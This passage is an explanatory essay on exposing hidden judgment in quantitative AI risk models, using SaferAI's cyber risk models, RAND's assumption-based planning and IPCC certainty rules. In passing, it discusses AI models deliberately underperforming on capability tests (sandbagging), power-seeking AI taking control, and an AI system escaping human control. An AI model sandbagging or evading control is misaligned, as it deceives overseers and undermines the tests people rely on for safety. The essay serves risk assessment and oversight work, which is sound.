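# Review practices that expose judgment hidden inside quantitative AI risk models

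## Where judgment enters a numerical AI risk estimate

A quantitative AI risk model uses scenarios, equations and numbers to estimate how likely, or how large, a harm from artificial intelligence is. The result may be an expected loss in dollars per year, or the chance of a catastrophe before a given date. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to an actual harm, and risk estimation, which assigns those steps a likelihood and a severity. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long done both. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray,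 Barrett et al., 2025) points out that AI developers have mostly set limits on what an AI model can do in tests, rather than on how much harm would follow.

Unlike aircraft parts, AI has hardly any failure records, so the people who build a risk model have to ask experts, extrapolate from laboratory tests, or guess. Before they assign any numbers, they choose the model's structure, which is the set of scenarios and steps it includes and how these combine. They then give values to its parameters, such as attempts per year or the chance that a step succeeds. The final figure alone does not show these choices.

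Published estimates take different forms. The timelines model behind AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, gives a range of dates for when AI will outperform the best human programmers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems permanently take control from humans before 2070. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with strong records tried to persuade one another about the chance of human extinction by 2100. AI developers, including Anthropic, publish risk reports in which they judge how likely their own AI models are to cause serious harm. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, estimated the yearly dollar losses from nine kinds of AI-assisted cyber attack.

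### A $20 million example

An invented case is small enough to take apart completely. Suppose 200 criminal groups use AI to defraud companies, and each group makes 4 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if the group gets into the company's network (chance 0.5), then reaches the payment system (0.4), then moves the money out before anyone stops the transfer (0.25). Each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is

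200 actors × 4 attempts × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25) × $500,000 = $20 million a year.

That is 800 attempts with a success chance of 0.05, so 40 successes.

The analyst has already limited the scope of the calculation to victims' direct losses, leaving out police work, insurance premiums and distress. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that this planning stage determines which kinds of impact get emphasis and how success is measured. Because the calculation counts only dollars, a hospital attack that killed people but caused little financial loss would barely change the estimate.

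The multiplication inside the brackets is a bigger decision than it looks. Suppose the three figures are separate chances: half of all companies would let the group in, 40 percent have a payment system it could reach, and 25 percent would fail to stop the transfer. Suppose also that a single thing, the general quality of a company's security, decides all three steps. Then the worst-defended 25 percent of companies fail at every step, and an attempt succeeds against exactly those companies. The joint chance is 0.25, not 0.05. Successes rise from 40 to 200 and the loss from $20 million to $100 million, and not one of the inputs has changed. (The same three figures would also allow a joint chance of zero, if the companies that are easy to enter were never the ones with a reachable payment system.)

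Multiplying the probabilities is right when each one is conditional on success at the steps before it. If half of 1,000 attempts get in, 500 remain. If 0.4 means "of the attempts that got in, 40 percent reach the payment system", 200 remain, and if 0.25 is conditional in the same way, 50 finish. The result is 0.05 however strongly the steps are correlated, because the conditional figures already account for the correlation. If the three figures were instead unconditional, the conditional figures for the companies with uniformly good or bad security would be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.625, which multiply to 0.25. The estimate therefore differs by a factor of five depending on how the analyst worded the question to the expert, and a reader who sees only a table of three probabilities can't tell which wording was used.

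So far each parameter is a single number. Analysts usually prefer to give each one a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws every parameter at random from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of results. The analyst must also choose a distribution for each range, which sets how likely each value is to be drawn. Suppose an expert thinks there are at least 100 actors, at most 600, and most likely 200. A PERT distribution, which weights the most likely value four times as heavily as either end, has an average of (100 + 4 × 200 + 600) / 6 = 250 actors. With everything else fixed, the expected loss becomes $25 million. A triangular distribution over the same three numbers averages 300 actors and gives $30 million.

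The ranges come from people. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting probabilities or quantities, with ranges, from those who know the field. In a Delphi study, experts work in rounds, estimating alone, seeing and discussing the group's answers, then estimating again. The analyst decides which experts to invite and how to handle their disagreements. If one expert puts the overall chance of success at 0.01 and another at 0.09, the ordinary average is 0.05 and the loss stays at $20 million. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0.03, which lowers the loss to $12 million.

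Choosing how to summarize the results also takes judgment. If nine in ten simulation runs give a loss of $10 million and the tenth gives $110 million, the mean loss is $20 million and the median is $10 million. An insurer would care most about the $110 million loss.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents SaferAI's nine risk models, which follow the same plan as the invented example in far more detail. The method has six steps. The team selects scenarios, breaks each one into parameters, and estimates the risk without AI, called the baseline. It then picks test results that indicate what an AI model can do, has experts translate those results into new parameter values, and combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Uplift is the increase over the baseline, in a risk or one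 of its parameters, that the team attributes to the use of AI.

In the methodology paper's example, crossing types of attacker, target and attack method gives 560 combinations, of which the team kept nine. These range from an amateur who redirects invoices by phishing, through ransomware gangs, to espionage by a highly capable state. The team favoured attacks with a historical record and dropped implausible pairings and near-duplicates. It also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to give attackers noticeable help. Estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, but that proportion doesn't apply to cyber crime in general because the team had excluded attacks where it expected no such help. As in the invented example, harm is measured only in dollars, though the authors acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill.

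Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The steps inside the success chance come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving sideways through a network. An attack succeeds only if every included step does. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. An attack that has reached a step has passed all the earlier ones, so multiplying these conditional probabilities is valid. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede that they do not connect the number of actors to the chance of success, although more criminals would presumably try an attack that works more often.

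The team has some discretion over how finely it divides an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match with a test of an AI model, and they show where a defence would help most. But each added division forces the team to name particular routes, and experts who picture different routes can supply figures that together fit no actual attack. Any route the team has not named gets a probability of zero. Errors also compound. If the model multiplies nine uncertain figures, raising each by 10% multiplies the result by about 2.4.

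For the estimates with AI, the team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each one, it asked the experts what value the parameter would take for criminals with full access to an AI model if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Inferring a ransomware gang's behaviour from a puzzle score is the boldest judgment in the exercise. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, so experts estimating a phishing step have to infer from hacking skill how well an AI model would deceive a bookkeeper.

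The team approached 43 security experts, and nine accepted. For each parameter and each task, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They answered again after an online discussion. With ten parameters and five tasks, that came to about 50 such answers per round, and the team had the resources to do this for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, it had a language model play five invented experts. Only one outside specialist checked each baseline. In one of these reviews, SaferAI planted false figures to see whether the specialist would object.

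Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and takes every parameter from that person, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. All experts count equally, whatever their track record. The team fitted beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, to probabilities and PERT distributions to quantities. In the human panel's results, a long tail of very high outcomes pulled the mean above the range that holds the middle half of outcomes, so reporting the median instead would have lowered the headline figure.

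Several simplifications shift the estimate in a known direction. The authors assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI model, and they leave out most of what defenders might do in response. Both choices raise the estimate. Leaving out unnamed routes lowers it, and not treating rare, enormous losses separately probably does too. There is no particular reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

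### One baseline, guess by guess

The authors print one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks without AI on companies of 75 to 250 employees:

10 actors × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The ten actors are gangs of about ten people who rent their ransomware from larger operators. To count them, the authors gather evidence of some 80 such operators but tally the customers of only eight, with 150 each for the three largest and 50 each for the other five, or 700 in total. They assume that a third of these customers, rounded down to 200, are gangs of the right size. They then assume that 40 percent of those gangs target smaller companies, that 40 percent of those that do both encrypt and steal data, and that 29 percent of the gangs still included break in through software flaws. This gives about nine gangs, which they round to ten. The authors find their sources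 unclear on the share that both encrypt and steal, and they choose 40 percent because it comes from the most directly usable source. For their upper bound they use 70 percent. Changing only this share to 70 percent in the central estimate gives 16 gangs and a loss of roughly $165 million.

The modelers considered three values for attempts per year. They based 150 on the working capacity of a ten-person gang, 350 on records of successful attacks, and 400 on the steady income a gang needs to keep its members motivated. They chose 200, giving more weight to capacity. They calculated both 350 and 400 by dividing a number of successes by an assumed success chance of about 10 percent, but used 6.4 percent in the final multiplication. Using 6.4 percent throughout would have raised those two values to about 550 and 625. Attempts and success chance are separate parameters in the formula, but the estimate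 of attempts depends partly on an assumed success chance.

The 6.4 percent is the product of nine figures between 0.5 and 0.9. For the step in which the attacker's code has to run undetected, the best guess is 50 percent, with a range of 20 to 90 percent. The damage figure combines $650,000 for recovery with $165,000 for ransom, and the ransom amount is based on the assumption that 30 percent of victims pay. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 56 percent of victims paid and got their data back.

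The paper compares its total with an outside estimate. Scaled up to all the gangs it assumes exist, its figures imply about $600 million a year in ransoms worldwide, while the research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024. This is only partly reassuring, because an undercount of criminals offset by an overestimate of income per criminal would pass the same test.

### Why bother with numbers

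This list of guesses is also the best argument for the method, because the guesses are visible only because the formula needed a value in each slot and the authors recorded where they got it. Two analysts who call the fraud risk in the invented example "moderate" and "serious" can argue for a long time. If they instead say $20 million and $100 million and publish their calculations, they can see that they agree on every input and differ only about whether the steps depend on one another. Murray and colleagues give locating disagreement in this way as one of their main reasons for publishing figures. Numbers also allow sensitivity analysis, which measures how far the result moves when an input or an equation changes, and so shows which disagreements are worth resolving.

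A numerical estimate can also be shown to be wrong. If a risk model implies a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, the modelers have to explain the discrepancy, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" can be defended after almost any outcome. In practice, this test is hard to apply because AI capabilities and crime statistics both change from month to month, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that it is difficult to link changes in one to changes in the other. They hope to register predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, which would be a better test than waiting for the crime figures.

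On the other hand, people may trust a number more than its sources deserve. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification, but they warn of a "quantitative bias" toward indicators that look precise and accept that putting a figure on risk always takes some judgment. The $102 million figure, for example, has three significant digits but is based on estimates of 10 gangs (range 1 to 40) and 200 attempts per gang (range 75 to 500). Multiplying the two low ends gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the two high ends gives 20,000. Both extremes are unlikely, but a reader who sees the total in a summary has no indication of either.

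SaferAI writes of its results, "We do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making", and suggests using them to compare and rank risks instead. That advice is sound for some comparisons but less reliable for others. An error in the baseline number of gangs mostly cancels when one divides the loss with AI by the loss without it, provided the experts scaled their answers from the baseline they were shown. The error remains when a government compares ransomware with sabotage of power stations to decide where to spend the next million dollars of defence.

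## Assumption registers and assumption-based planning

SaferAI discloses many of the simplifications in its cyber risk models, but a reader has to collect them from different places. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't account for attack routes beyond the ones they listed. They explain in the middle of the method why they skip some estimates of uplift, and they warn near the end of the limitations that the results depend on accurate tests of AI models. An assumption register lists such statements together, with the evidence for each, its influence on the result and the sign that would show it to be wrong, and someone has to keep the register up to date.

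### Assumption-based planning

One method for building such a list comes from military planning. Around 1990, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, were helping the US Army think 25 to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends to a most likely future, which looked like a much weaker approach after the Soviet bloc collapsed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting instead from what the Army's existing plans took for granted. Because their method checks an existing plan, it also suits a finished risk model.

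The 1993 study *Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, and deliberately leaves its truth out of the definition. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" counts as an assumption, although it sounds like a fact, because someone inferred the number from indirect measurements. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title calls such assumptions load-bearing. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing. Its assumption that it would have allies was not, because its plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone on some occasion, even though it spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside them.

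The RAND team read the documents behind a draft Army doctrine, interviewed the people who wrote it, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 openly, and the other eight were implicit. The team found the implicit ones partly by looking for choices. An army that stresses attack over defence presumably believes something about the world that makes attacking the better option. A promise to train high-quality soldiers isn't evidence of any assumption, because no army would plan to do the opposite. Dewar and colleagues print nine assumptions as examples and consider only the implicit ones arguably load-bearing.

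A risk model can be read in the same way. SaferAI asked its experts about the hardest task an AI model can solve. That question makes sense only if an AI model that solves a hard task can also solve the easier ones, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this.

The next step is to find the vulnerable assumptions, those that some plausible event could break within the planning period. To collect such events, the RAND team ran a Delphi study that 16 people started and 14 finished. Participants imagined that they had just slept for 30 years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's purpose. Their questions showed what they thought might change. The team matched the answers to the list of assumptions and took four assumption-event pairs forward. If a list is too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest dropping the entries with the lowest product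 of importance and chance of failure. They advise doing this reluctantly, because planners would once have dropped the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe.

Each vulnerable assumption then needs a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption is becoming more or less safe. Signposts for technology are fairly easy to write, because a rival usually demonstrates a weapon some years before fielding it. Political signposts are harder to write. For example, if the United Nations intervened in one conflict in place of the United States, that would hardly show that it had become the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues doubt that even seven interventions in a row would be enough to show it.

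Their best example of a good signpost comes from the oil company Shell. It was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would pay off only if gas prices held up. Prices depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worked out what kind of reform in Moscow might end that agreement and who might lead it. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser.

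The last two steps are shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of relying on an unreliable car for a dinner date, having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is a hedging action. Risk modellers can seldom make the world fit their assumptions, so their closest equivalent to shaping is improving the evidence about them, for example by commissioning a test of how well AI models deceive people. They could hedge by publishing a second estimate that uses the opposite assumption.

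### Checks in intelligence and nuclear safety

Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check. The CIA's handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer*, recommends it at the start of a project. Analysts review the current conclusion, write down all its premises, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold. The handbook's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper, in which such a check might have stopped investigators from narrowing the suspect profile too early.

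The check covers roughly the first half of RAND's method, and its results are easy to lose. Artner, Girven and Bruce note in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that a reader of a finished intelligence paper often can't tell whether the analysts checked their assumptions, unless a note mentions it. A register at least leaves a document that an outsider can ask to see.

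In nuclear power, the documents also affect what the regulator examines. The industry's quantitative risk models, called probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), trace the chains of failures that could damage a reactor. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about a parameter's value, about the right way to represent a process, and about what the analysis has left out. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, publishes a companion method for identifying and describing the second kind.

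Under a separate NRC guide, *RG 1.200*, staff don't have to review all of a plant's PRA in depth if it meets the guide's requirements. They can concentrate on the key assumptions and on the areas that concerned the peer reviewers. This saves a lot of work but makes omissions more serious, because staff may overlook an assumption that isn't listed unless a peer reviewer catches it.

### What an entry should contain

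A good entry starts with a statement specific enough to be proved false. "Forty percent of gangs of this size both encrypt and steal data", a guess in SaferAI's ransomware baseline, can be checked, while "The data on ransomware gangs are adequate" is too vague. The entry should then record where the assumption enters the risk model, who chose it, when, and which alternatives that person rejected. The 40 percent guess enters the count of gangs, and one alternative is 70 percent, the baseline's upper bound.

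The entry should also give the direction and rough size of the effect if the assumption is wrong, which sensitivity analysis can supply. The upper bound would raise the count from ten gangs (rounded up from about nine) to 16, and the yearly loss from $102 million to roughly $165 million. A signpost might be a survey of incidents that puts the share above 55 percent. Someone must be responsible for watching for that survey and deciding what to do when it appears. Old versions should stay visible, with dates, so that outsiders can see when and why the modelers changed their minds.

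The field for evidence is the easiest to fill with reassuring adjectives. The NUSAP system, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in 1990, asks for a score instead. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the figure, its unit and its range, and the assessment is the analyst's judgment of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree describes how people arrived at it. In a common version, assessors give 0 to 4 points on each of four criteria:

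- **Proxy:** how closely the thing measured matches the thing the analyst wants to know.
- **Empirical basis:** from crude speculation (0) to a large sample of direct measurements (4).
- **Method:** from no visible rigour (0) to the best available practice (4).
- **Validation:** from no check at all (0) to comparison with independent measurements of the same quantity (4).

A risk model might use hacking puzzles to estimate how much an AI model helps a criminal deceive a bookkeeper. An assessor might give this 1 for proxy, 1 for empirical basis (the numbers are experts' guesses), 2 for method (the elicitation procedure is established but the question is new) and 0 for validation. The total is 4 out of 16, or 0.25. Another assessor could reasonably arrive at 6. The four separate scores are more useful than the total, because a careful method can't make up for a poor proxy.

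Pedigree is most useful when an analyst considers it together with influence. In the invented fraud example, the expected loss is $20 million. Suppose the estimate of $500,000 in damage per success comes from hundreds of insurance claims. This estimate has a large influence, since a 10 percent error moves the result by 10 percent, but the claims rule out a much bigger error. Suppose the $500,000 also includes $5,000 for staff time, which is a pure guess. Tripling it raises the expected loss by only 2 percent. The number of criminal groups is also a guess, and changing it from 200 to 100 or 600 changes the expected loss to $10 million or $60 million. An analyst with one week to spare should use it to research the number of groups.

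RAND's ranking uses the chance that an assumption will fail, which is related to, but different from, its pedigree. A careful count of today's ransomware gangs would have an excellent pedigree but could be out of date in six months. A register for a subject that changes as fast as AI should record both the pedigree of each assumption and its chance of failing.

### A sample register for SaferAI's risk models

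The assumptions in the table below come from SaferAI's two papers. The signposts, their thresholds and the order of priority are illustrations that SaferAI has not endorsed.

| Priority (illustrative) | Assumption disclosed by SaferAI | Likely effect if it is wrong | Signpost (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests show what an AI model can really do | All estimates with AI are too low | With better tools or prompts, the same AI model solves a task one level harder |
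| 2 | Baseline statistics describe attackers who got no real help from AI | Baseline too high, uplift too low | Investigators find AI in a tenth of attacks from the years the statistics cover |
| 3 | One benchmark per parameter is enough | Could go either way | Two AI models with equal scores differ widely in a phishing trial |
| 4 | Attacks succeed only by the listed routes | Estimate too low | Over 10 percent of successful attacks in a year's incident reports used another route |
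| 5 | The number of actors does not vary with the chance of success | Estimate probably too low | The count of active gangs jumps within a year of a rise in success rates |
| 6 | AI adds nothing to steps that already succeed more than 85 percent of the time | Estimate too low, by at most 18 percent per step | Defenders push the success rate of such a step below 85 percent |

The assumption that testing is accurate comes first because SaferAI's authors expect it to matter most. Testers may miss some of what an AI model can do, either because they make too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Test scores feed all nine risk models, so one such error would lower every estimate at once. Murray and colleagues have not yet represented this possibility explicitly, but they write that if they did, its influence would dominate that of any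 other parameter.

The baseline assumption is easy to overlook. In the paper on the nine risk models, Murray and colleagues assume that any AI available to baseline attackers could not solve even the easiest benchmark task used in the paper. They support this by noting that their statistics mostly predate wide use of AI by criminals, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of the 40 Cybench hacking puzzles in May 2024. But that is still five puzzles, so the assumption depends on which five GPT-4o solved, or on criminals having made little use of it. Replacing these statistics with newer ones will also become harder as more attackers use AI.

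Murray and colleagues say they used only one benchmark per parameter because eliciting estimates for more would take too much work. With five tasks from one benchmark, an expert makes five estimates for each parameter, but with five tasks from each of two benchmarks, the expert would have to consider 25 combinations. As a partial check, they had the language model that stood in for experts estimate uplift from Cybench and then from BountyBench. The two sets of estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, but both benchmarks test hacking, so this agreement is not evidence about phishing.

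A leak term is a small probability that the attack succeeds in some way the risk model does not describe. SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity, which is certainly too low. In the ransomware baseline, the chance of success is 0.064. If unlisted routes independently gave an attacker another 2 percent chance, the total would be 1 − (0.936 × 0.98), or about 0.083, and the yearly loss would rise from $102 million to $132 million. Nobody knows whether 2 percent is the right figure.

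The missing link between the chance of success and the number of actors has a smaller and less obvious effect. Experts can allow for newcomers when they estimate the number of actors, so the risk models don't entirely ignore the attraction of an easier crime. But the simulation has no direct link that makes it sample more actors when it samples a higher chance of success. Suppose there are either 10 or 30 gangs, each making 200 attempts, and the chance of success is either 0.05 or 0.15, with all values equally likely. If the two vary independently, the average is 20 × 200 × 0.10 = 400 successes. If 30 gangs always go with 0.15 and 10 gangs with 0.05, the average is (900 + 100) / 2 = 500 successes, which is 25% more. SaferAI takes all the values in a run from one expert, which restores some of this link, but only to the extent that experts who expect more success also expect more actors.

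Reviewers can safely leave the 85 percent rule until last. If a step already succeeds 85 percent of the time, even perfect AI help with that step can multiply the whole attack's chance of success by at most 1 / 0.85, or 1.18. With three such steps the limit is 1.63, so it is worth counting them before setting the rule aside. If better defences lowered a step's success rate to 60 percent, AI could help much more, and the modelers would need to ask the experts about that step.

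### Proposals for AI

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose making this kind of disclosure a legal condition for developing AI. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California. They list ten assumptions that developers rely on when they use tests to argue that an AI model is safe. Three concern existing models: the testers have thought of every relevant threat, a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The other seven concern forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for testers to notice them and stop.

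Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify several of these assumptions when the danger is people misusing an AI model, because testers can learn to think like criminals and can have better access to the model than criminals do. They see no current way to justify the assumption about drawing out full abilities when the danger is an AI system causing harm on its own initiative. They want developers to publish their assumptions and justifications where this is safe, and outside experts to review them. Regulators could stop development if a developer fails to list its assumptions or justify them adequately.

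RAND's approach is much more permissive, since a planner with a weak assumption watches it, prepares for its failure and carries on with the plan. The choice between the two depends largely on whether a signpost would leave time to react. Ransomware gangs multiply over months, so defenders can respond, but if an AI system escapes human control, the first clear sign might be the harm itself. The stricter rule gives developers a reason to omit awkward assumptions or overstate the evidence for them, so it would need reviewers who can notice both. A standard list like the ten in *Declare and Justify* would help, because reviewers could at least see which assumptions a developer skipped.

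In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, assessors work through a standard classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of action, and of the areas it could affect. They trace paths from these to harm and place the risk in broad bands, documenting their assumptions and uncertainties throughout. This gives later readers a record of one assessment, but it may not be kept up to date.

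Jackson and colleagues, who report on a workshop with 22 experts, focus mainly on updating. They consider tracking assumptions more tractable than testing a whole risk model against outcomes, because the catastrophes it models have not happened. They propose a system that records the assumptions behind every parameter, with the evidence and the level of confidence. When news arrives, for example from threat intelligence, incident databases or logs of how attackers use AI services, the people who maintain the risk model could look up which assumptions it casts doubt on. AI companies hold the logs, so an outside group would need their cooperation to watch some of the most informative signposts.

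The participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule alone would be too slow in some periods and wasteful in others. Plausible triggers include a new kind of attack campaign, new capability test results, the failure of a core assumption, and the release of a significantly more capable AI model. The last is a poor signpost by RAND's standard until someone defines "significantly". For SaferAI's risk models, it could mean that the new AI model can reliably solve the next of the five tasks the experts saw.

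Jackson and colleagues discuss tracking but cite no published AI risk model with a maintained register. Developers and research groups may keep private registers. SaferAI's papers contain much of the material for a public register, but they record what the authors thought in December 2025.

### Assumptions nobody writes down

A register can include only assumptions that somebody has noticed. Dewar and colleagues say that planners can never know when their list is complete, so they recommend repeating the exercise and bringing in outsiders. The Army case gives some support for using outsiders, since RAND's researchers drew up the list of 23 assumptions from outside and eight of them were implicit. Dewar also recommends presenting a list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages newcomers to point out obvious omissions. Dewar reports that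 people have found some of the most critical assumptions this way. This is a good argument for publishing a register, because few newcomers see a private one.

Some assumptions are missing because nobody wants to write them down. The Army's draft doctrine assumed that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, which its writers were unlikely to question in print. An AI developer's risk report might similarly assume that the company will eventually release the model. Dewar and colleagues suggest that an organisation should review such assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary. A private review may help the organisation, but it doesn't reveal the assumptions to outside readers.

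People can also see an assumption clearly and still ignore a warning about it. Dewar's book opens with US officers in 1940 dismissing out of hand a colleague's suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. A written record would have shown who dismissed the suggestion and why, but it would not have forced anyone to act.

There is little evidence on whether registers change decisions. Dewar describes two cases. In 1987 the RAND team found that a proposed military doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that America would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the doctrine's writers revised it in response. In late 2000 the team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume an endless boom. The planner agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done much about it. Both accounts come from the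 method's inventor, and neither shows what would have happened without the method. Dewar and colleagues conceded in 1993 that no short-term result could prove a planning method, and proposed to judge theirs by whether planners found it useful.

The evidence from intelligence work is more independent but hardly more encouraging. Artner and colleagues found in 2014 that none of the agencies they spoke to routinely measured whether structured techniques, including the key assumptions check, improved analysis. They also found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the errors they target. Academic studies suggest that a related technique, appointing a devil's advocate, sometimes makes people more confident in the view they already held. In a small pilot study, Artner and colleagues did find that intelligence papers using structured techniques generally considered a broader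 range of outcomes than papers without them, but this may be because more careful analysts chose to use the techniques.

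## How the IPCC records and reviews its judgments of certainty

An assumption register lists what an estimate depends on. Readers also need to know how sure the authors are of the result, and why. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has given its authors written rules for reporting both since 2000. For an assessment, the authors read published research rather than doing their own, and judge how far to rely on it, much as a risk modeller does when choosing a value from conflicting sources. Three working groups cover the physical climate, the impacts of climate change, and ways of limiting it. Each writes a long report and a short summary for policymakers.

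### Confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask lead authors to express certainty on two scales. One of these, confidence, is a judgment of how sound a finding is, in five levels from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. Confidence should increase with evidence and agreement, but no formula connects them, so two teams can give identical ratings and still choose different levels. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings without a confidence level.

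Likelihood is the probability of a definite outcome, which authors take from measurements, simulations or expert judgment. Each term stands for a band:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95 percent probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an exact range or a full distribution when report authors have enough information to give one.

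The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales measure different things. The chance of rolling a double six is 1 in 36, which is "very unlikely" on the likelihood scale. Someone who has examined the dice can give that figure with very high confidence, while someone who has never seen them might give it with low confidence. Because a likelihood term doesn't express confidence, IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

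The note also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so it suggests that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts. If one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately. For example, they might have high confidence that a certain amount of warming would destroy a reef, but low confidence that the warming will occur.

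### From a summary sentence to its source

A traceable account is the passage in a chapter where authors describe the evidence and agreement behind a finding. Readers can find it using the section numbers given in brackets in the summary. GreenFacts reposts part of the IPCC's 2013 report on the physical climate, including the explanation of this system.

The 2007 summary on impacts stated with "high confidence" that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020. Under the rules of the time, "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10 of being right. A reader who follows the section numbers reaches the chapter on Africa, which took the figure from a 2003 policy paper about Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. That paper is very little support for a headline claim about a continent's food, and the words "up to" make the claim almost impossible to prove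 wrong.

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, singled out this sentence in its 2010 review of the IPCC. Its committee wanted every summary to show the ratings for evidence and agreement, because "limited evidence" next to the African figure would have warned readers who never opened the chapter. It also found that outsiders often couldn't tell whose judgment a rating reflected or how the authors had reached it. Mastrandrea and colleagues responded to the council's recommendations in their note and stopped attaching odds to confidence levels.

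### The review rounds

Experts, who volunteer by declaring their own expertise, comment on the first draft of each chapter. The authors revise the chapter, and experts and governments then comment on the second draft and on the first version of the summary. Governments comment in writing on the final version of the summary, then meet to approve it line by line. They accept the underlying report as a whole. At least two review editors per chapter check that the authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects real controversies.

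The IPCC (2024) gives these comment counts for its Sixth Assessment:

| Report | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical climate | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Limiting climate change | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |
| All reports | | | | 206,478 |

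Authors reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts. The drafts stay confidential during the review, but the IPCC publishes them with the comments and replies when the final report comes out. Many entries are mundane. In the IPCC's file for the second draft on the physical climate, Luxembourg thanks everyone involved, and a reviewer asks what happened to a deleted section he had commented on. The authors reply that the section was out of scope and that they passed the material to another working group, but they can't say whether that group used it.

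According to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), the number of comments grew by more than 260 percent between the Fourth and Sixth Assessments, and replying to them is a heavy workload for authors. The InterAcademy Council had proposed a lighter system in which review editors would pick out the most significant issues soon after each round. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other comments of substance, and ignore corrections of spelling and style.

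### An error that passed review

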